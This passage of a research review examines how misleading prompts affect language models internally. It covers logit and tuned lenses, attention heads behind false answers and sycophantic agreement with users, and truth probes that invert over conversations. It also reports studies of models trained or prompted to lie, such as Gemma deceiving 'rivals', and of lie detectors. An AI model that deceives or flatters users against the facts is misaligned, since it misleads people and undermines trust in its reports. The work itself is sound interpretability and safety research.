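Removing a head by setting its output to zero could itself reduce accuracy and hide part of the benefit. The head's usual output may be far from zero, so zeroing it doesn't put the model in the state it would be in if the head had detected nothing, and later layers receive activations unlike those in training. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the head's output with its average value instead.

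### A better lens

The logit lens assumes that middle layers store predictions in the same form as the last layer, which isn't always true. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave little useful information for some models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some words so heavily that its average predictions differed from the final layer's by four to five bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

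Their remedy is the tuned lens, which converts each layer's activations before decoding them:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues trained them on ordinary text to make the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. They didn't train on correct answers, so the training didn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

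An inaccurate lens could underestimate the information in early layers, making the correct answer seem to appear suddenly. It could less easily explain why accuracy falls in later layers with permuted labels but not with correct ones, since the same lens is used in both cases. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-demonstration experiment with the tuned lens, they found overthinking in more models, including BLOOM-560M, for which the logit lens is unreliable.

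### One bad example among several good ones

With permuted labels, the demonstrations are consistent with one another but conflict with what the model learned in training. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied demonstrations that conflict with each other. In their operator task, the model has to infer which operation a symbol stands for. If the prompt contains 4 ? 2 = 6 and 5 ? 3 = 8, the symbol means addition. The researchers then replaced one example with one that follows a different rule, such as 3 ? 2 = 6. In a second task, models learned made-up words for real things.

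The tests used two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points and a maximum of 58 on the operator task. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct. The size of the loss depended on the corrupted example's position in the list, although an example is equally good evidence in any position.

When a corrupted example turned a right answer on the operator task into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the corrupted rule 81 per cent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent of the time in Llama-3.2-3B.

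Without demonstrations, these models did no better than chance, so they had no knowledge to override when they answered wrongly. The right answer was the one that most of the examples supported. The experiment therefore tests how a network resolves conflicts between examples in its prompt.

Linear probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule from the early-to-middle layers onward. Jiao and colleagues also used the logit lens, with the prompt changed to ask for the rule itself, and neither rule appeared until the late layers. In the latest layer they show, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all the examples were right. The two probabilities rose together and the correct rule generally stayed ahead, so on average there was no late reversal like the one in GPT-J.

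Jiao and colleagues found two groups of heads that contribute to the errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early-to-middle layers, attend heavily to one position in the list, and their output changes sharply when the example there is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct rule over the corrupted one. The table shows how accuracy on corrupted operator problems changed when the researchers masked ten heads of each type. The changes are relative, so a gain of 8 per cent would turn a score of 50 into 54.

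| Model | Vulnerability heads masked | Susceptible heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +8.2% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6% | +1.9% | −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2% | +1.3% | −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0% | +1.4% | −4.9% |

The largest gains in the study were 11.1 per cent, from masking eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and 10.3 per cent, from masking five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. In the larger model of each family the gains were small, and some were within the margin of error. Masking these heads helped more than masking random ones in every comparison, so they probably contribute to the loss from a bad example, but most of that loss must have other causes.

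Ten of Qwen3-4B's top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with four of its top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking the early vulnerability heads also made the late susceptible heads shift less towards the corrupted rule. The early heads may pick up the bad example in task-specific ways, and a more general late mechanism may then fail to discount it.

### When a word only has to appear

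Part of a misleading context's effect doesn't depend on demonstrations. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If a prompt says that Japan is in Asia and then asks where Greece is, "Asia" becomes more likely. The word "Asia" alone has the same effect, and even an irrelevant word like "promotion" becomes a more likely answer once it has appeared. The increase was often ten- to a hundredfold, though from very low starting values.

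Entrainment doesn't require a repeated cue, as copying by an induction head does, but it does depend on meaning. The false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true sentence raised that of "Asia". False statements in the context may therefore do more harm than repetition alone, although Niu and colleagues don't explain why.

One way to find the attention heads responsible is to give each head an on/off switch, then train the switches to widen the right answer's lead over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, turning off 36 of the 1,024 heads was enough for questions about capital cities. The distracting capital ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens without the context and 37th or 38th with it. When the context was present but the 36 heads were off, the distracting capital fell back to about 1,290th.

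The right capital still ranked first in all these conditions, so the distraction reduced its lead but did not change the answer. On other subjects the lead was much smaller. For the colour of a fruit's flesh, the right answer was ahead of the distracting one by about one logit with the context present, and turning off 56 heads increased the lead to 11.

The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each subject, with some overlap. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to particular kinds of fact, which would make entrainment hard to remove in general. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) proposes instead that the mechanism is partly specific and partly shared. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to heads that make whole sentences from the context more likely.

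Entrainment and false induction heads both make a model more likely to output words that are in the prompt. Neither can directly explain why a model shown false answers about hydrogen, Saturn and *Hamlet* then gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, because "Sydney" isn't in the prompt. The errors that Simhi and colleagues produced with unrelated false answers are often of this kind, so they probably need a further explanation.

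### When the user names a wrong answer

A user's false opinion is another kind of misleading context. Researchers have traced its effect through the layers more closely than they have traced the effect of false demonstrations. The tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, and the option it named was always wrong. Seven models of about 7 billion weights chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference for any answer in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model moved towards the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and towards the user's answer if they had.

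In Wang and colleagues' curves, the right answer never became strongly preferred at any layer when the prompt contained the opinion. They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but the opinion seems to have kept the preference from forming. GPT-J, by contrast, reached right labels in its middle layers but then output wrong ones.

They also used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Copying from a run without the opinion cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and copying in the opposite direction caused agreement. This is causal evidence, but it does little to locate the effect, because the patch was at layer 32, the last in the model, where almost everything that determines the answer has already been computed.

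Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched every layer in turn. They used only questions that a model answered correctly by itself and wrongly after the user's opinion, which meets the strict definition of a switch into false answers. At each layer $\ell$, they replaced the last token's activations in the run with the opinion by those from the plain run. They then calculated how much of the original answer came back:

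$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the user's answer. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed all four options near 25 per cent until layer 16, after which either the right answer or the user's answer rose sharply. But patching began to restore the right answer earlier, at about layer 12. As a control, the researchers removed the opinion from the prompt and swapped the letters of two options, so that the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. Patching had almost no effect on those runs before layer 17, so the early effect came from the opinion and not from choosing a letter.

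The logit lens detects a signal only once it takes the form of a possible answer, so it missed the opinion's influence between layers 12 and 16, which took some other form. It could also have missed an effect of the demonstrations in GPT-J's early layers, where false and correct demonstrations gave similar accuracy. Finding out would require patching those layers too.

Chen and colleagues traced the early signal to a small set of attention heads, which they called "opinion heads". Linear probes could read the user's answer from these heads but had little success reading the correct one. The heads are not typical induction heads, which copy words from earlier in the text, because eight of the top ten were the same when the user described an answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

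Only four of the top ten heads were the same when the user merely expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?". Several of the other six carried the model's original, correct answer and apparently suppressed it. This is closer to a literal override, and it can lead to a wrong answer that nobody has mentioned.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placed a persuasive passage for a wrong option before questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. In each of four model families, one or a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the passage's effect on the answer. The strongest of these heads in Llama 3 was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues also saw the answer appear.

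This head copies whichever option it attends to. Its output forms one cluster for each of the four options, and when persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the right answer's cluster to the wrong answer's. Earlier heads respond to key words in the passage and change the signal that directs the copying head's attention. On this account, the right option is still available in the prompt, but the model selects another. That makes sense for multiple-choice questions, but an open question has no list of options.

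In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that the correct answer is overridden, at least in smaller models. Pandey measured how strongly a model leaned towards the correct verdict at each layer, and compared trials in which it agreed with a user's false claim with trials in which it disagreed. The difference between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, at more than twice its final size, and at layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the very end.

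Pandey interprets the earlier peaks as a sign that a model reaches the right answer and then loses it, and suggests that this process is more spread out in the 70-billion-weight model. The measure doesn't fit that interpretation well. If a model had reached the right answer in the agreeing trials and lost it later, the two groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate towards the end. The logit lens can't show whether the agreeing model still represents the claim as false.

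### Removing layers and heads as a remedy

If particular components cause the errors, disabling them might prevent the errors. The simplest way is to skip the last layers and take the answer from an earlier one. In GPT-J, this raised accuracy by ten points when the example labels were permuted and lowered it by 1.5 points when they were correct. But the layer has to be chosen in advance, and the best choice differs between models. The experiments also required only a single label, and a model that has to write a paragraph may need its last layers for other things.

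Removing heads is more selective. When Niu and colleagues turned off the 36 heads for capital cities, accuracy at correcting spelling and translating words fell by at most three percentage points. Chen and colleagues eliminated most of Llama's agreement with false opinions by removing a few opinion heads, with little loss on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. These tests measure whether a model can still answer when there is no misleading context, but they provide less evidence about whether it can still learn from a user who is right.

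Some methods adjust heads without removing them. Sun and colleagues reduced the effect of persuasion by making a small change to the weights that determine what their copying heads attend to. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses linear probes to find where a model's activations predict sycophancy, then shifts those activations while the model is running. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial assistant can't apply them.

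Disabling the wrong heads can make a model agree with false claims more often. When Pandey disabled a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond to both false statements and false opinions, the model's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 28 to 81 per cent, which shows that those heads had been helping it resist such claims. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, disabling the corresponding heads made no significant difference, probably because other components did the same work. Disabling a few heads may therefore reduce false agreement only in small models.

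## Does the model still represent the truth while it answers falsely?

A model might represent a claim as false before it forms an answer, in a way that the logit lens can't detect. To check for this, researchers train a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements or answers from false ones. If the probe still identifies the true answers after a misleading prompt, the activations contain information about the truth, whatever the model outputs.

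Early experiments suggested that models usually still represent the truth while they answer falsely. A 2026 study of long conversations found that some truth probes became systematically wrong, which makes the earlier results harder to interpret.

### Finding the truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels showing which answers were true. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", added each answer in turn, and recorded the model's activations. They then subtracted the average of all the "yes" activations from each one, and did the same for "no", so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word had been added.

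The probe converts the two sets of activations into $p^+$, the probability that the "yes" version is true, and $p^-$, the probability that the "no" version is. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). The formula doesn't determine which group of answers is true, so they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

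Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent.

The researchers then put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell in accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

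This result became well known as a sign that a model can represent the truth while answering falsely, but it rests on one model. None of the other five models lost more than three points of accuracy, and GPT-J's accuracy rose. Correct answers in the prefix also had a similar effect to absurd ones, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the added answers rather than their falsehood.

The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA they examined. The figures above come from the encoder, which reads the text. In the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did.

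### Models trained to err when they see a name

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They taught each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

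They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Questions on which Alice and Bob disagree show which one it learned. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false item above every true one. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob and Alice a probe recovered:

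$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, with probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best type still recovered 75 per cent.

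Probes from the middle layers transferred best, while those from later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. This resembles the late decline Halawi and colleagues saw in GPT-J. The last layer still contained information about the truth, but a probe trained on Alice's prompts no longer reliably detected it. When Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on the right answers in Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's prompts.

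Some of the tasks made it likely that the model would still represent the truth. A model more or less has to work out the correct sum to accept only sums whose first digit is one too high. Other prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of a region, so the "false" answer could correctly describe what Bob thinks. The models also learned during training to respond to the name, which is different from being misled by the content of a prompt.

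### Truth probes over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that had no special training to answer falsely. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had the right answer "Yes" and half "No". They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if it had replied. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token in each layer, trained a probe on 90 per cent of the questions, and kept the rest for testing.

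The probe defines a direction in the activations, which the researchers call the factuality direction. If $\phi(q, a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

A positive margin means that the probe tends to score the true answers as more factual than the false ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

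The researchers first told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse all its answers, and gave it two examples. The margin on held-out science questions became negative. The probe might have been detecting the appropriate answer, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as true, and used it in later experiments.

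The researchers could train such a probe, which supports the hopeful view. On opposite day, Gemma answered only 11.8 per cent of general questions correctly, but a direction still separated true answers from false ones.

The researchers then replayed two conversations written by or with other models, as if Gemma had been the assistant. In one, taken from earlier published work, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (supposed energy centres in the body) and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemma then answered correctly.

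| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The new probe's margin on general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative even though the probe had been trained to withstand opposite day, so it rated the false answers as the factual ones.

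The chakras result is more convincing than the one about subjective experience. The researchers counted a language model's denial that it has subjective experiences as the factual answer, but whether it has them is disputed. If the right answer is uncertain, a change in the probe's score doesn't clearly show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Extending the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies reversed much of the change but left the margin negative. Oddly, this exchange also reduced the margin on general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

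Openly fictional text had much less effect. The margin on related questions hardly moved after the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved more after a story about a language model becoming conscious, but still far less than after the conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, without its beliefs necessarily changing. The argument between the two copies supports this view, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every turn. The stories are also consistent with it, since the assistant wrote them as fiction and not as its own claims. But the evidence comes from only two stories and a handful of conversations, so other differences between the texts could also have mattered.

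### Why did the probes survive in one case and not the other?

In the quirky models, probes from the middle layers usually found the right answer. In Gemma, the inversion appeared at the first layers where the probe could detect factuality, and the probe did not work on the topic of the conversation at any earlier layer. The researchers describe this point as about a third of the way through the network, though in their layer-by-layer results it is at around layers 24 to 26.

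The type of probe doesn't seem to explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times at Gemma's middle layer and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of the general questions correctly when no text preceded them. After the conversations, these probes often scored at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic. Many also did worse than chance on general questions, so CCS was less reliable than a probe trained with labels.

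It also doesn't seem to matter much that Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the answer token. The best probes in the quirky models also used the answer token, and Burns and colleagues took their activations after adding an answer. In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used the token before the answer. Pushing the activations in a certain direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras in a fresh session, but less often after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects with and without the conversation.

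Model size may contribute. In the same family, the 12-billion-weight Gemma showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little. The quirky models had 410 million to 12 billion weights, so they might have been less susceptible to this change. However, the smallest Gemma may just have been worse at following the conversation. Within the quirky models, probes also recovered more of the truth when the original model was more capable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if size alone were responsible.

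Whether a model still represents the truth may depend on why it answers falsely. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied explicit instructions to lie, using 156 wordings. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were almost opposite in the late layers. The model appears to identify the truth and then reverse it to follow the instruction.

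Their evidence is much weaker for cases where the model agrees with a user's false opinion. They describe a similar rotation, but in their significance test it was no larger than chance would produce ($p = 0.632$). They also told the model to be sycophantic in that test, so the model didn't start agreeing on its own.

An instruction to lie may not change how the model processes the question, only what it does with the result. A long role-play could affect how the model interprets the question from the start, so that "chakras" already means what it meant in the conversation. This would explain why the inversion appeared so early in Gemma, but nobody has tested it by giving one model both kinds of prompt and comparing the layers. Lampinen and colleagues report layer-by-layer results for the conversations but not for opposite day.

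Another study suggests that ordinary false information also has effects of its own. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far adding a relevant passage turned the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For a given statement and layer, they calculated the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\lVert v_c \rVert \, \lVert v_n \rVert}\right)$$

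where $v_c$ and $v_n$ are the truth directions with and without the passage. The angle was near 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, and in three of the models this angle grew again in the later layers. So contradictory text changes the direction more, but the middle layers still seem the best place to look for what the two conditions have in common.

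Adarsh and colleagues instructed the models to support or reject each statement and kept only the cases where the models complied. Their experiment therefore shows how the representation of truth changes with context, but not whether the models would have treated the passage as true without that instruction.

### Role-play without an inversion

Role-play does not always invert a truth probe's output. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. For each character, they compared false claims the person would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

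Llama adopted the character's identity in every test when the system prompt described the character in detail. When given 32 biographical questions and answers instead, without the character's name, it did so about half the time. In both conditions, the probe rated false claims the character would have believed as slightly truer relative to other false claims. This shift was much smaller than the inversion in Gemma.

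The researchers placed each claim in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token. They report similar results with the claims in the assistant's turn, though one might expect a stronger effect there because a character needn't agree with what a user says. The remaining differences include the models, the form of the questions and the role-play itself. A description of Darwin gives a model a character to play, while in the chakras conversation the assistant has already asserted over many turns the same claims that the researchers test it on.

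### What does an inverted probe show?

A probe that always rates the false answer higher still carries information about the truth, because anyone who knew about the inversion could reverse its scores and get the right answers. A probe scoring at chance would be much better evidence that the information was lost.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can invert even though the truth remains easy to read. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model replied with letters whose meanings changed every time, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

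A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals at the last layer, so it was almost perfectly inverted. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same test data. With allies, the true value is also the answer the model should give, so nothing in the training data tells the probe which of the two to detect. With rivals they are opposites. If $A_{\text{truth}}$ and $A_{\text{answer}}$ are the AUROCs when we grade the first probe as a detector of the truth and of the required answer, then

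$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

A score near 0 for truth is therefore the same result as a score near 1 for the required answer.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected a value copied from the prompt rather than a fact the model had worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. Probes could often recover the value in that version too, but none of the models deceived rivals reliably, so the main result remains unconfirmed for inferred facts.

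Lampinen and colleagues included opposite day in their probe's training data, which dealt with the most obvious form of this problem. But the probe could have learned something else that matched the truth in every training example, such as what the current speaker takes to be true. An assistant that follows the opposite-day instruction reverses the true answer, so in a sense the speaker still holds the ordinary view of the facts. The assistant in the chakras conversation speaks as someone who holds a different view. A probe that detects the speaker's view would therefore work on opposite day and invert after the chakras conversation, as theirs did.

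If that is right, another direction in Gemma might still separate truth from falsehood about chakras. To find it, one could train a probe on general questions and chakra questions asked within the conversation, then test it on new questions of both kinds. Gemma answers the general questions correctly there and the chakra questions falsely, so a probe that only detected the answer Gemma was going to give would fail on one of the two kinds. Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a test.

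Jayabahu found a case in which retraining made this kind of difference. When probes trained on both allies and rivals were applied unchanged to the version with inferred values, one probe's AUROC fell to 0.282. Probes retrained on that version reached 1.000 by layer 24. A fixed probe can therefore fail in a new context even when a different probe would detect the truth.

### What would it mean for the model to know?

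In one sense, a misled model still has the knowledge to answer correctly, because the prompt hasn't changed its weights. It will usually give the right answer in a fresh session, which is how Simhi and colleagues identified known questions. But the model may not use that knowledge while it processes the misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues made a similar distinction, writing that their method requires a model to be capable of judging whether an input is true and also to be actively doing so.

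A successful truth probe doesn't prove that the model represents the truth. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Lampinen and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that such probes don't reliably identify what a language model believes. Part of their evidence was that probes trained on simple statements fail when the word "not" is added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same failure in early layers. From layer 4, a probe could classify simple facts almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 it systematically labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers did much better. The early probes had found something that matched the truth only in their training data, and this couldn't be seen from their high scores.

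When the prompt contains information, "true" can also mean either consistent with the prompt or factually correct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that an answer that follows a false passage is acceptable if the task is to report what the passage claims, but not if it is to state a fact. A probe that rates such an answer as true may be detecting agreement with the passage.

Even a probe that detects the truth may find information the model isn't using. Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction, but this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found more of an effect in Llama 3 8B. After several false sentences, altering the part of the activations that distinguishes true from false tended to make the right answer more probable. This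 suggests that the model was using this information and that, after false sentences, the information made the right answer less probable. The experiment covered only facts about which language a person speaks.

Sturgeon and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour. They use "belief" as shorthand for a probe's score together with how firmly the model defends a claim, without assuming that models literally have beliefs. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then told the model that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

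A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on 300 answers in a historical character's voice defended the character's false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, and its probe scores barely changed. More intensive character training raised that rate to 62 per cent and moved the probe scores further. The two measures were also weakly correlated across individual claims ($r = 0.21$). By this standard, the lightly trained model was playing a part, whereas more intensive training had begun to make the model treat the character's views as true. Running the same test on Gemma after the chakras conversation would help show whether the inverted probe reflects more than role-play.

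For now, truth probes can't reliably reveal what a model believes in an arbitrary context. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), four kinds of lie detector all did better on more capable models when a prompt led the models to lie. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

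## Why would training on text teach a model to do this?

A model that answers falsely after a few false statements may be doing what it was trained to do, which is to predict how a document continues. A document may well continue with something false, and some authors are less reliable than others. Someone who writes that vaccines contain microchips is more likely than a medical journal to write, a few lines later, that astronauts never landed on the Moon. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict text better by inferring how reliable the author is. A model that has learned to do this would also do it with a prompt, so after three false answers it would predict a fourth.

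The argument depends on two claims, that false statements cluster in the text models learn from and that training teaches models to use this clustering. Researchers have demonstrated the second claim in small artificial settings and found signs of it in real models, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence for the first.

### Modelling the author

The idea that language models model authors goes back to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). On this view, a model that predicts a text well has to infer something about what the text's author believes and wants. The model as a whole needn't believe anything, because its training text comes from people who disagree with one another.

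Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Articles by authors who believe only A or only B don't contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does.

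Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who had written them. When the network generated new articles, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent were consistent with a B author, and 36 per cent mixed the two sets. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time. Andreas could also make the network write A articles 89 per cent of the time by starting it from its average state on A articles.

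Product reviews have a similar structure, since reviewers disagree but each review is usually consistent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

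An author's attitude to a pair of trousers is much simpler than an author's reliability on every subject. As evidence that models can infer reliability, Andreas used the TruthfulQA prompts, particularly the better scores after the prompt about the careful Professor Smith. But most of that improvement came from non-answers, so it is weak evidence that GPT-3 inferred what a careful author would say. Andreas also stresses that real models infer only narrow parts of an author's beliefs and goals, and often fail to infer even those.

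### A worked example

A small calculation shows how quickly a few false answers could change a prediction. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 95 per cent of sources are reliable and answer truthfully 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent are unreliable and answer truthfully only 30 per cent of the time. After $n$ false answers in a row from one source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the source is unreliable:

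$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid n \text{ false}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.70^n}{0.05 \times 0.70^n + 0.95 \times 0.05^n}$$

The chance that the next answer is true is an average of 95 and 30 per cent, weighted by how likely each type of source is.

| False answers so far | Chance the source is unreliable | Chance the next answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 92% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% |
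| 3 | 99% | 30% |

The change is fast because an unreliable source gives a false answer 70 per cent of the time and a reliable one only 5 per cent, so each false answer multiplies the odds that the source is unreliable by 14. A true answer divides those odds by only about three, so it takes more than two true answers to cancel a false one.

Earlier mistakes change the prediction only because mistakes cluster in some sources. If every source were right 92 per cent of the time, a false answer would give no information about the next one, and the predicted chance of a correct answer would stay at 92 per cent however many mistakes came before it.

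After three false answers, the true answer in the table still has a probability of 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent may be spread over dozens of different mistakes. If so, the true answer is still the most likely single answer, and a model that always picks the most likely one will give it. It will give a false answer only if one mistake becomes more likely than the truth, as "Sydney" might for the capital of Australia. On this account, misleading contexts should do the most damage on questions with a well-known wrong answer.

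### Do false statements cluster in real text?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call the assumption behind this calculation the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They tried to check it against real documents, using a collection in which annotators had marked whether each event in an article happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions where the label was certain, and about 2.1 per cent of these were "certain-false". If the certain-false mentions were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair would be certain-false about 0.044 per cent of the time. For pairs within a single article, the figure was 0.090 per cent, about twice as high.

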